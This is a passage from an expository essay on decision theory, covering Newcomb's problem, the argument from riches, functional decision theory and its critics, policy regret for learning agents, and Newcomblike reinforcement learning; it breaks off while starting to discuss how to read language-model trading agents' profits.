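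Both sides accept all four long-run averages for the one-boxer and the two-boxer, so playing more rounds wouldn't settle the dispute. They disagree about whether a comparison of the two choices should hold fixed the circumstances that correlate with a choice but aren't caused by it. Causal theorists hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, which puts two-boxers $1,000 ahead. Evidentialists let the contents vary with the choice, which puts one-boxers $799,000 ahead when the predictor is 90% reliable.

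## Counterexamples to the argument from riches, and what a fair test would be

If the argument from riches counts against causal decision theory, a problem in which evidentialists predictably end up poorer should count against evidential decision theory. Lewis concluded in 1981 that no such problem could exist. Several philosophers have since proposed examples, and the disputes about them mostly concern which choices to average over.

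### Bets on baseball

In a 2008 example by Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees and the Red Sox play each other many times, and the Yankees win 90% of the games. Before each game, an agent must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent chooses, a perfect predictor announces whether the bet will win or lose.

An evidentialist always bets on the Red Sox. If the bet is going to win, the Red Sox pay $2 and the Yankees only $1. If it is going to lose, the Red Sox cost $1 and the Yankees $2. But the Red Sox rarely win, so the evidentialist's average result per game is

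0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

An agent who always bets on the Yankees gains $0.70 per game. Arntzenius argued that causal decision theory recommends this, because the announcement alone doesn't make either team more likely to win. Over 1,000 games, the two agents' bets turn out as follows:

| | Always bets on the Yankees | Always bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bets | 900 at +$1 | 100 at +$2 |
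| Losing bets | 100 at −$2 | 900 at −$1 |
| Total | +$700 | −$700 |

Bets on the Yankees come out $1,400 ahead of bets on the Red Sox overall. But among winning bets, those on the Red Sox do $1 better per bet, and the same is true among losing bets. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most bets on the Yankees win and most bets on the Red Sox lose.

Ahmed and Price reply that Arntzenius averages over the wrong bets. As Wells explains the reply, before hearing the announcement, an agent expects to do better by betting on the Yankees, and evidential decision theory recommends that bet. After the announcement, the theory recommends betting on the Red Sox, but by then the agent expects to do better with that bet. Evidentialists seem to do foreseeably worse only if we combine the recommendation from after the announcement with the expectation from before it.

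This reply is consistent, but causal theorists make a similar one about Newcomb's problem when they compare only agents who find the same amount in the opaque box. Evidentialists therefore need a reason to group the bets by the announcement but not Newcomb choices by the contents of the box. Their reason is that the agent knows the announcement but not the contents. Schwarz objects that this sense of "foreseeable" already assumes evidential decision theory, and his objection applies here too. He would group choices by the facts outside the agent's control, such as which team wins. A bet on the Yankees is $2 better than the other bet when they win and $4 worse when they lose, so its average advantage is 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $4 = $1.40 per game.

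Another weakness of the example is that a causal theorist may not keep betting on the Yankees. After hearing that the bet will lose, a causal theorist prefers the Yankees only if they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. But an agent who expects to bet on the Yankees and lose must also expect the Red Sox to win, which is a reason to switch. Once the agent switches, the same reasoning favours the Yankees again. Wells therefore considers a version where the agent can pay a small fee to silence the predictor for all the games. He finds that evidentialists and causal theorists would both pay it, bet on the Yankees and end up equally rich.

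### Equal chances of a cheque

Wells's own example adds a predictor to the box that Watson took for free and Dudley bought for $3,000, which contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. After the coin toss that determines the contents, the predictor predicts whether the agent will pay and sets a light:

| | Predicts that the agent takes it for free | Predicts that the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On | On or off, by coin toss |
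| Bill in the box | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, but has to pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is always right. If the light is on, an agent who pays for the box certainly gets the cheque and gains $3,000. An agent who takes it for free has a two-thirds chance of the cheque and gains an average of $2,667. If the light is off, an agent who pays loses an average of $3,667, while one who takes the box for free certainly gets the bill and loses $4,000. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should therefore pay for the box whether the light is on or off.

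Before seeing the light, everyone agrees that this is a bad plan, because agents who pay, like Dudley, lose $2,000 on average, while those who don't, like Watson, gain $1,000. An evidentialist who foresees the effect of the light therefore pays the fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, still takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives each of them the cheque half the time, so better opportunities can't explain why the causal theorist is richer.

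An evidentialist could avoid the fee by committing in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that causal theorists can't commit themselves either, but still make money. Weatherson reports another objection, from Ahmed (2020), that the two agents have different evidence when they decide whether to look, because they know they will follow different theories after seeing the light. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that the agents don't face the same decision problem. Weatherson answers that the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations, since one-boxers expect the opaque box to be full and two-boxers expect it to be empty.

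Ahmed is right about the decision whether to look. Looking would cost the evidentialist an average of $2,000, and the fee reduces this loss to $1,000, so paying it is sensible. But the evidentialist needs this protection only because of the choices they would later make under evidential decision theory. A judgment of the whole decision procedure has to include those choices, and the procedure then does worse than the causal one.

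Evidentialists who pay to avoid information can still end up richer than causal theorists. Wells also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which agents see inside the opaque box unless they pay a fee. An evidentialist who looked would take both boxes, whatever was in them. With a 90% reliable predictor, taking only the opaque box without looking earns $799,000 more on average than taking both, so an evidentialist would pay up to that much not to look. If the fee is small, evidentialists end up much richer than causal theorists. Agents who look for free and then take only the opaque box do even better, although Wells calls this insane.

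### Choices that give away a coin toss

Weatherson's example is a game in which both agents have the same beliefs at the point where their choices differ. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon has heard what the agent said but hasn't seen the coin, and has already predicted the agent's strategy almost perfectly. The agent's payoffs are:

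| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, agent says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, agent says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, agent says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every agent says "Up". After tails, the result depends on what the demon expected. A demon who expects "Up" after both results learns nothing from hearing it and guesses at random. This gives the following averages after tails:

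| | Demon expected "Up" after tails | Demon expected "Down" after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Agent says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

The demon is almost always right, so after tails an evidentialist compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". What the evidentialist says therefore always reveals the coin toss to the demon, and the evidentialist gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of causal decision theory, which compares how much the agent forgoes with each choice, recommends "Up" because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. An agent who follows it always says "Up", so the demon has to guess, and the agent averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. Other causal theories, including Arntzenius's, recommend "Down", and agents who follow them also average 42.

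Ahmed's objection to Wells doesn't apply here, because both agents know they would have said "Up" after heads. An evidentialist could still argue that "Down" earned 10 more points in the rounds where the two agents chose differently. The 180 points evidentialists lose after heads come from rounds where everyone makes the same choice. As in the baseball example, the evidentialist looks better when we compare choices made with the same information, but worse when we average over the whole game.

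Weatherson also argues that which theory earns more overall depends on a number that neither theory uses at the point where they disagree. If we replace the payoff of 400 with x, the agent who follows Gallow's theory averages (108 + x)/4, while the evidentialist still averages 42. The evidentialist therefore earns more if x is below 60 and less if it is above 60. But x is a payoff after heads, and neither agent's choices change as long as x is positive. Weatherson concludes that for almost any two theories, someone can construct a problem in which one of them earns more, and that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from riches. He doesn't extend this conclusion to theories that judge a choice by the plan it belongs to. An agent who fixed a complete plan before the coin toss would consider x, and would change the plan when x passed 60.

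### Paying to dilute bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein propose an example in which nobody predicts anything except the agent's own behaviour. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will release John if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. He doesn't see the result, but he twice sees a light that is green 90% of the time after heads and red 90% of the time after tails. Whenever it is red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

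We can count the red lights in 2,000 repetitions, half of them with heads and half with tails:

| | Red lights after heads | Red lights after tails | Share after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 200 | 1,800 | 90.0% |
| John always pays | 290 | 1,890 | 86.7% |

When John sees red, paying is evidence that he is slightly less likely to be tortured. If he cares enough about that, evidential decision theory recommends paying. But the kidnappers torture him in 1,000 of the 2,000 repetitions whether or not he pays. He spends an average of $1.09 per repetition, which only buys extra red lights, including some in repetitions where they release him. Isaacs and Levinstein see this as proof of Lewis's charge that evidential decision theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news.

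One could reply that John's calculation depends on a disputed view about evidence. Some philosophers think that when he sees red, he learns only that at least one of the lights is red. If so, his probability of torture is 0.495/0.59, or about 84%, whether he pays or not, so he has no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order. John then never has the same experience twice, and on all the major views his probabilities are again 90% and 86.7%.

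A more restrictive version of evidential decision theory might not recommend paying, because it would require that a choice still look best to an agent who is sure of making it. Isaacs and Levinstein don't accept this solution, because the requirement sometimes rules out every option. Their example is artificial, but it is stronger than the previous three because paying appears beneficial only if we count red lights. If we count people, those who pay face the same risk of torture and have less money.

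### Testing theories instead of acts

These examples show that evidentialists don't always end up richer, but they don't identify a theory that does. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) proposes judging a decision theory by how well it works, like a medical treatment, and asks what an experiment testing such theories should vary. If it varies the act and keeps everything else fixed, including the contents of the opaque box, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If it varies the agent's decision theory before the prediction, theories that recommend one-boxing earn more, because the agent's theory also affects what the predictor puts in the box.

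Greene thinks the second experiment captures what is appealing about the argument from riches but doesn't think it vindicates evidential decision theory. Evidentialists' success in the original problem doesn't generalize to the version where both boxes are transparent, because there they take both boxes, just as causal theorists do. With a 90% reliable predictor, both groups average $101,000, while agents who take one box whatever they see average $900,000.

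A theory that did well in Greene's experiment would also have to handle cases where an act is only a symptom. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives most of them cancer, but smoking is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1 million. On the standard reading of evidential decision theory, an agent should refrain if smoking is evidence of even a 0.1 percentage point higher risk. If we group people by what they do, those who refrain seem better off. But if an experimenter assigned decision theories at random, the lesion would be equally common in every group, and agents whose theory told them to refrain would lose the $1,000 and gain nothing.

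Causal theorists have trouble with a problem based on the story of a man who flees Damascus to escape Death and finds Death waiting in Aleppo. Death almost perfectly predicts which city the agent will choose. For $1, the agent can let a truly random coin decide, which gives a 50% chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a causal theorist would refuse to pay, because causal decision theory treats Death's location as independent of the agent's choice, so choosing a city directly seems to offer at least the same chance. If survival is worth $1 million, refusing saves $1 and loses an average of $500,000. Greene suggests that causal theorists could avoid this by treating the choice as between a predictable and an unpredictable way of breaking a tie.

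Greene examines several theories designed to succeed in his experiment and finds none fully satisfactory. One requires agents to stick to plans they have already made, which doesn't help an agent who learns about the prediction only when the boxes appear. Another requires agents to follow the plan they would have chosen before they had any evidence. Under a causal reading, that plan depends on how likely an agent without evidence would think it is that the prediction has yet to be made, and Greene sees no clear way to determine that probability. He suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem.

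### Functional decision theory and fair problems

Functional decision theory tries to recommend both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and recommends the output that would lead to the best result. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents a peer-reviewed version. Suppose an agent and an exact psychological copy choose separately whether to cooperate. Each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if neither does, and an agent who defects alone gets $1,001,000. A causal theorist defects because this adds $1,000 whatever the copy does. A functional theorist cooperates, reasoning that both are computing the same function and so will reach the same answer.

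Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. An accurate predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so if the agent decided differently, the prediction would differ too. A lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions, so it would be the same whether or not the agent smoked. Their theory therefore recommends taking one box and smoking. It also recommends taking one box when both boxes are transparent.

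Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win everywhere. A mind reader could give a million dollars only to evidentialists, or only to people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They therefore claim success only in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, not on how the agent decides. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. Greene uses a similar condition. He compares punishing people for their decision theory and then faulting the theory to poisoning every patient who receives a flu treatment and then concluding that the treatment doesn't work.

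The condition excludes mind readers who reward evidentialists, but it doesn't exclude every problem that seems unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who keeps a copy of a functional theorist and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but others can avoid it by acting differently from the copy, and the functional theorist can't. They consider this unfair and would compare the functional theorist's result with that of a causal theorist who faces a copy of a causal theorist. But they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem, so they have no formal definition of fairness. They report only that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival.

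Fairness in this sense also leaves open which cases to average over. In another of their examples, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a computer program from publishing information that would cost the agent $1 million. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the agent will pay. Agents who would pay always get blackmailed and lose $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of the agents who would refuse, the average loss among all agents who would refuse is $900. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing, even after the demand has arrived.

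### Objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz (2018) replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent who is already being blackmailed can no longer choose to avoid being blackmailed. In the example with the computer program, refusing is $100 better on average for everyone the blackmailer considers, but $999,000 worse for those who have received the demand. Schwarz thinks that a person in this position should obviously pay, but he admits that he can't prove it from premises that functional decision theorists would accept.

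*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more extreme example. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor expected the agent to take the right one. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees the bomb and reads in a note that the predictor expected it to take the right box. Functional decision theory still recommends taking the left box, even though the agent will burn to death. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows exactly what each option will lead to should choose the one with the better result.

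Abram Demski, who works on related theories, defends the recommendation in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He argues that a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge an agent's whole policy by its expected result from the beginning. An agent who always takes the right box pays $100 every time, while one who always takes the left box pays nothing but dies in one case in a trillion trillion. Judged this way, the left box is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. Another commenter adds that the example should include what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, an agent could plan to take the left box when that box is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb.

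Demski's proposal makes the comparison precise, but it doesn't show that an agent who can see the bomb should care about the cases in which there would have been no bomb. MacAskill similarly argues that even if someone could define the class of fair problems, they would still have to explain why success in that class shows that an act is rational.

It is also unclear what functional decision theory recommends in many cases. An agent whose function outputs "one box" has to consider what would happen if the same function gave a different output, a mathematical impossibility. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so in ordinary mathematical reasoning this supposition implies both that the box contains a million dollars and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for reasoning about such suppositions and treat this as an open problem.

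MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute different functions if the foreign minus sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if it means "positive" in that country. The same ambiguity could arise between an agent and a predictor, and the theory's advice would depend on how we resolved it.

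Schwarz also describes a case in which functional theorists seem to lead worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so under the theory he should have children, while a causal theorist in his position would remain childless and be happier. Functional theorists could call this problem unfair because the man's existence depends on his father's choice and not his own. But the payoffs in the cooperation problem also depend on someone else's choice, so functional theorists would need to explain why that problem is fair.

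Both critics accept that choosing what kind of agent to be is a different question from choosing an act. MacAskill thinks causal decision theory can answer both questions, so it can recommend both defecting in a particular case and becoming someone who cooperates. Schwarz agrees that an engineer should consider which situations an agent's dispositions will lead it into, but he would change the agent's goals instead of its decision theory. A causal theorist who would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail also refuses to pay, so a blackmailer who can predict this has no reason to make the threat.

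## Learning agents in environments that react to their policy

Philosophers mostly discuss Newcomb's problem as a single choice. A learning agent faces the same kind of situation many times, and its earlier actions can change the situations it faces later. Ordinary regret can then rank agents in the wrong order, even without a predictor.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 99, for a total of 104, while an agent that always cooperates gets 300.

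External regret compares an agent's score with what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. The defector faced one cooperation and 99 defections. Constant cooperation would have earned 3 points against those moves, so the defector's regret is zero. The cooperator faced 100 cooperations. Defecting every time would have earned 500 points, so its regret is 200. But no agent can get 500 points from tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat stops cooperating after the first defection.

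De Farias and Megiddo give this example in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. They point out that algorithms designed to minimize regret learn to always defect in this game.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that lets the opponent react to the alternative strategy as well. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff at step t, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far. Then

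external regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

| Against tit-for-tat | Total | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Arora and colleagues note that an algorithm can "cheat" on external regret. If the opponent responds to a certain action by giving no reward in the next round, whatever the agent does, the agent can keep repeating that action. Its regret stays low because every alternative would also have earned nothing in those rounds.

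No agent can keep its policy regret low against every possible opponent. Any agent has some first action that it takes with a positive probability p. An opponent could give 1 point every round unless the agent starts with that action, in which case it gives nothing after the first round. Over T rounds, the agent's expected policy regret is then at least p × (T − 1). An agent that starts by tossing a coin between two actions loses about half of the available points on average. Its external regret is zero, because nothing it does later affects its rewards. As with the traps discussed earlier, this loss isn't evidence of a flaw, because the agent had no warning.

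The agent can do better if the opponent remembers only its last m actions. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary bandit algorithm and make it repeat each action for a whole batch of rounds, then learn only from the batch's average payoff. Earlier batches can affect at most the first m rounds of a new one. The remaining rounds show what the action pays when the agent sticks to it. Against tit-for-tat, batches of three rounds are long enough:

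| Points in three rounds | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate three times | 9 | 6 |
| Defect three times | 7 | 3 |

In a single round, defecting always pays more. Over three rounds, cooperating does.

Batches slow learning. If an algorithm's ordinary regret grows as √T, its policy regret with batches grows as T^(2/3). In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) credit later work with proving that no bandit algorithm can make policy regret grow more slowly. For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an opponent that remembers one move, the 2012 bound is about 43,000 points over a million rounds, or 4% of the maximum. Over 100 rounds it is about 90 points out of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

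De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm also follows each strategy for a stretch of rounds, and makes the stretches longer over time. It judges each strategy only by the rewards earned while following it. They report that the algorithm can lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Their guarantee requires a "flexible" opponent, which means that the average reward from following a strategy eventually stops depending on what happened before. Ryabko and Hutter require a similar condition, value-stability, which lets an agent recover from its early mistakes.

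An opponent that isn't flexible might play at random for ten rounds, then let the agent win every later round if its first ten choices matched a secret pattern of heads and tails. An agent can find the right pattern, one of 1,024, only by luck.

Low external regret can rule out low policy regret. In a game that Arora, Dinitz and colleagues construct, an agent that has just taken the same action twice gets half a point for repeating it and a full point for switching. It gets nothing if its previous two actions differed. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that never switches earns about 500 points and has an external regret of about 500. An agent that alternates between two actions earns almost nothing and has almost no external regret.

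The conflict disappears if both players use what Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call stable algorithms, whose behaviour changes little after a few unusual moves by the opponent. Low external regret then implies low policy regret for brief changes of strategy. The players can still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents end up defecting almost all the time and earn about 1 point per round instead of 3. Neither has much policy regret, because a few rounds of cooperation wouldn't have changed what the other did.

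### Predictors that know the policy

In a policy-dependent environment, payoffs or transitions depend on the agent's policy and not only on the actions it takes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it chose, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving might look better because it causes fewer accidents. But if every car of this type drives carefully and other drivers know it, they may start cutting these cars off, which makes journeys longer and reduces the safety benefit of careful driving.

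Newcomb's problem can work in the same way. Suppose an agent plays many rounds and takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p but can't foresee the agent's random draw, so it fills the opaque box with probability p. The average payoffs are

one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

the agent's overall average: 1,000 + p × 999,000

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more at every value of p. A learner that gradually shifts its policy towards whichever action currently pays more will therefore take one box less and less often. Each percentage point it shifts gains $10 per round from the transparent box and loses $10,000 from the opaque one. It ends up averaging $1,000 per round, while an agent that always takes one box averages $1 million.

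The regrets follow the same pattern as in the game against tit-for-tat. The two-boxer has no external regret but has a policy regret of $999,000 per round. The one-boxer has an external regret of $1,000 per round and no policy regret.

If the predictor can foresee the draw itself, one-boxing always pays $1 million and two-boxing always pays $1,000. This is an ordinary bandit problem, and the same agent learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that most versions of Newcomb's problem work this way. They consider theirs more realistic for AI, because someone who reads a program's code may be able to work out its probabilities, but the program can draw random numbers that outsiders can't predict.

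Earlier experiments used a predictor with a fixed accuracy for each choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) describes a simulated underwater robot that decides whether to repair an oil leak. Not repairing cost 1,000 less whatever the prediction was, but a prediction of repair lowered the cost enough that repairing cost less on average if the predictor was more than 75% accurate. Over 10,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs, two standard learning algorithms learned to repair above this threshold and not to repair below it. Near the threshold, one of them chose roughly at random.

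These learners behaved as evidential decision theory recommends. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that this holds generally for agents that repeat whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems. But the result depends on whether the agent repeats policies or individual choices. If the predictor knows only the policy, policies that one-box more often earn higher rewards, but under any given policy, two-boxing earns slightly more than one-boxing.

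### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues describe such problems with a model they call a Newcomblike decision process. It has states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the transitions and rewards may also depend on the policy. They study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action in each state and choose mostly by these estimates. Let q(a | π) be the true value of action a in a given state while the agent follows policy π. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest value under that same policy:

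π(a) > 0 only if q(a | π) = max over b of q(b | π)

Bell and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Its probability of taking an action with the highest estimated value must approach 1, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy converges. The reason is that if the policy converged while giving lasting probability to an inferior action, that action's estimated value would eventually be lower than the best action's, and the learner would stop taking it. Standard algorithms meet the accuracy condition if they keep exploring, use suitable learning rates and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy. Such environments always have at least one ratifiable policy.

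The best policy may not be ratifiable. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor knows only p, always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because under that policy taking two boxes would pay $1,001,000. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. In Death in Damascus, if Death knows only the agent's probabilities, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy.

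A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent with the same policy, and both get 2 points if both choose *a*, 1 point if both choose *b* and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable. Choosing *b* two-thirds of the time and *a* otherwise is ratifiable too, but earns only two-thirds of a point on average. Two identical learners could therefore end up with different average rewards because of what happened early in their runs.

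A learner that stops exploring can also settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable in this sense, because it never learns what reward the actions it has given up would bring. Such a learner could always one-box, and it would then collect more reward than a learner that explores more thoroughly.

### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy learner never converges in Death in Damascus. It takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small share ε of rounds, when it tries something else. As ε shrinks, it can't keep choosing each city half the time, which it would have to do to converge.

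A softmax learner can randomize, because it chooses each action with a probability that increases with the action's estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested one in a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5 points. Avoiding Death earns 10, and meeting Death in Damascus earns nothing. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They varied how quickly the learner became greedier and ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each speed. The learner reliably found the best policy when it became greedier slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges, because it moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

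Failing to converge isn't always bad for the agent. In another example from Bell and colleagues, an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the agent does. The agent gets 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which loses 3 points per round on average. In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy learner with ε at 1% kept changing its favourite move, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues suspect that it never settles, but haven't proved it. Such a learner loses only about 0.09 points per round on average, because the opponent usually plays the same favourite move and most rounds are draws.

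The same can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores in 10% of rounds and values each action by its average payoff so far. While it favours one box, the opaque box is full 90% of the time, so one-boxing pays $900,000 on average and two-boxing $901,000. The learner's average for two-boxing may eventually exceed its average for one-boxing. But once it favours two boxes, the opaque box is full only 10% of the time, so the average for two-boxing soon drops and the learner returns to one box. It never settles on one action, but it takes one box in about 90% of rounds and averages about $900,000. Bad luck at the start could keep it on two boxes for a while, earning about $101,000 per round.

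This learner earns a lot because its average payoffs are misleading. It collected most of its one-boxing payoffs while the box was usually full and many of its two-boxing payoffs while the box was usually empty, so its policy at the time confounds the comparison. A learner that kept its estimates up to date would correctly estimate that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, and could end up with only $1,000.

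### What the low payoff shows

In this repeated version, both sides of the debate about Newcomb's problem can fault the learner's procedure for its low payoff. The learner's policy exists before the predictor acts, and that policy causes the box to be full or empty. Causal decision theorists already agree that an agent who can influence the prediction should become a one-boxer.

An agent with the same goal and the same information could use a better procedure. It could keep p at 10% for one batch of rounds and at 90% for another, then compare its average payoffs, which would be about $100,900 and $900,100. The original procedure is flawed because it credits each payoff to an action, although the policy affects the payoff much more.

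Whether this flaw matters depends on the environment. If the environment doesn't react to the agent, testing whole batches only slows the agent down. With two actions, it raises the bound on regret over a million rounds from about 3,100 points to about 21,000. Anyone judging the agent therefore has to ask whether it had any reason to expect a predictor, or could have noticed that its rewards fell as its policy changed.

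An agent that knows how the predictor works doesn't need to experiment. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of them.

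In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy α, and predicts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore adds 10 × (2α − 1) dollars from the opaque box and loses $1 from the transparent one, so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An ordinary calculation of each policy's expected reward from those numbers would give the same answer, so the experiment shows the benefit of comparing policies but not of infra-Bayesianism.

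Their other experiments test the worst-case rule, although without a predictor. In one, the arm that usually gives the higher reward may carry a small risk of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Caution helped here, since a Bayesian agent whose prior treated only 1% of worlds as risky had a median regret of 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, caution raised the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. The program handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing states.

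### Rewards for choices the agent never made

When an environment reacts to an agent's policy, external regret can measure the agent against payoffs that no agent could collect. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an extreme example with two options. The first always pays half a point. The second pays 1 point if the agent's program chooses the first, and nothing otherwise, so an agent that chooses the second never gets the point. When regret is calculated with the agent's actual choice held fixed, it is half a point for either choice, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that earns half a point from one that earns nothing.

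Oesterheld and colleagues propose a criterion that uses only rewards the agent actually received. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which specifies an option and predicts its reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by choosing the option it specifies. The agent may reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions. The agent also must not overestimate its own rewards on average. In the example, an agent that meets this criterion learns to take the half point, because a hypothesis that predicts more for the other option fails every test. For the same reason, the agent would learn to take one box if the predictor could foresee each choice.

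Two agents that meet this criterion can still earn very different amounts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when such agents play against each other, they can converge to any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent could earn anywhere from slightly more than 1 point per round to the 3 points for mutual cooperation.

An agent's reward may come from an overseer who judges its choices rather than from the money it makes. Oesterheld (2019) shows that the agent's choices then depend on both the decision theory it uses to maximize its score and the one the overseer uses to calculate the expected value of those choices. In Newcomb's problem, if the overseer holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, two-boxing always scores $1,000 more than one-boxing. An agent trained on these scores could have a high total reward but very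 little money.

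## Reading the profits of language-model agents

A language-model agent's profit is easy to read from its account balance, but it can depend on market movements as well as the agent's decisions. In the first season of Alpha Arena, a public trading contest in October and November 2025, six models traded $10,000 each for about 17 days, and the organisers warned that early success might be luck. Because all six traded on the same days, the contest was a kind of paired comparison, but pairing cancels the market's movements only if the agents hold similar positions. If one agent bets on rising prices and another on falling prices, the gap between their profits mostly reflects which way prices moved, and nobody can repeat those 17 days.

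### Market exposure and stock picking

Investors split a return into beta and alpha. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the average return that this movement doesn't explain. They estimate both by fitting

r − c = α + β(m − c) + ε

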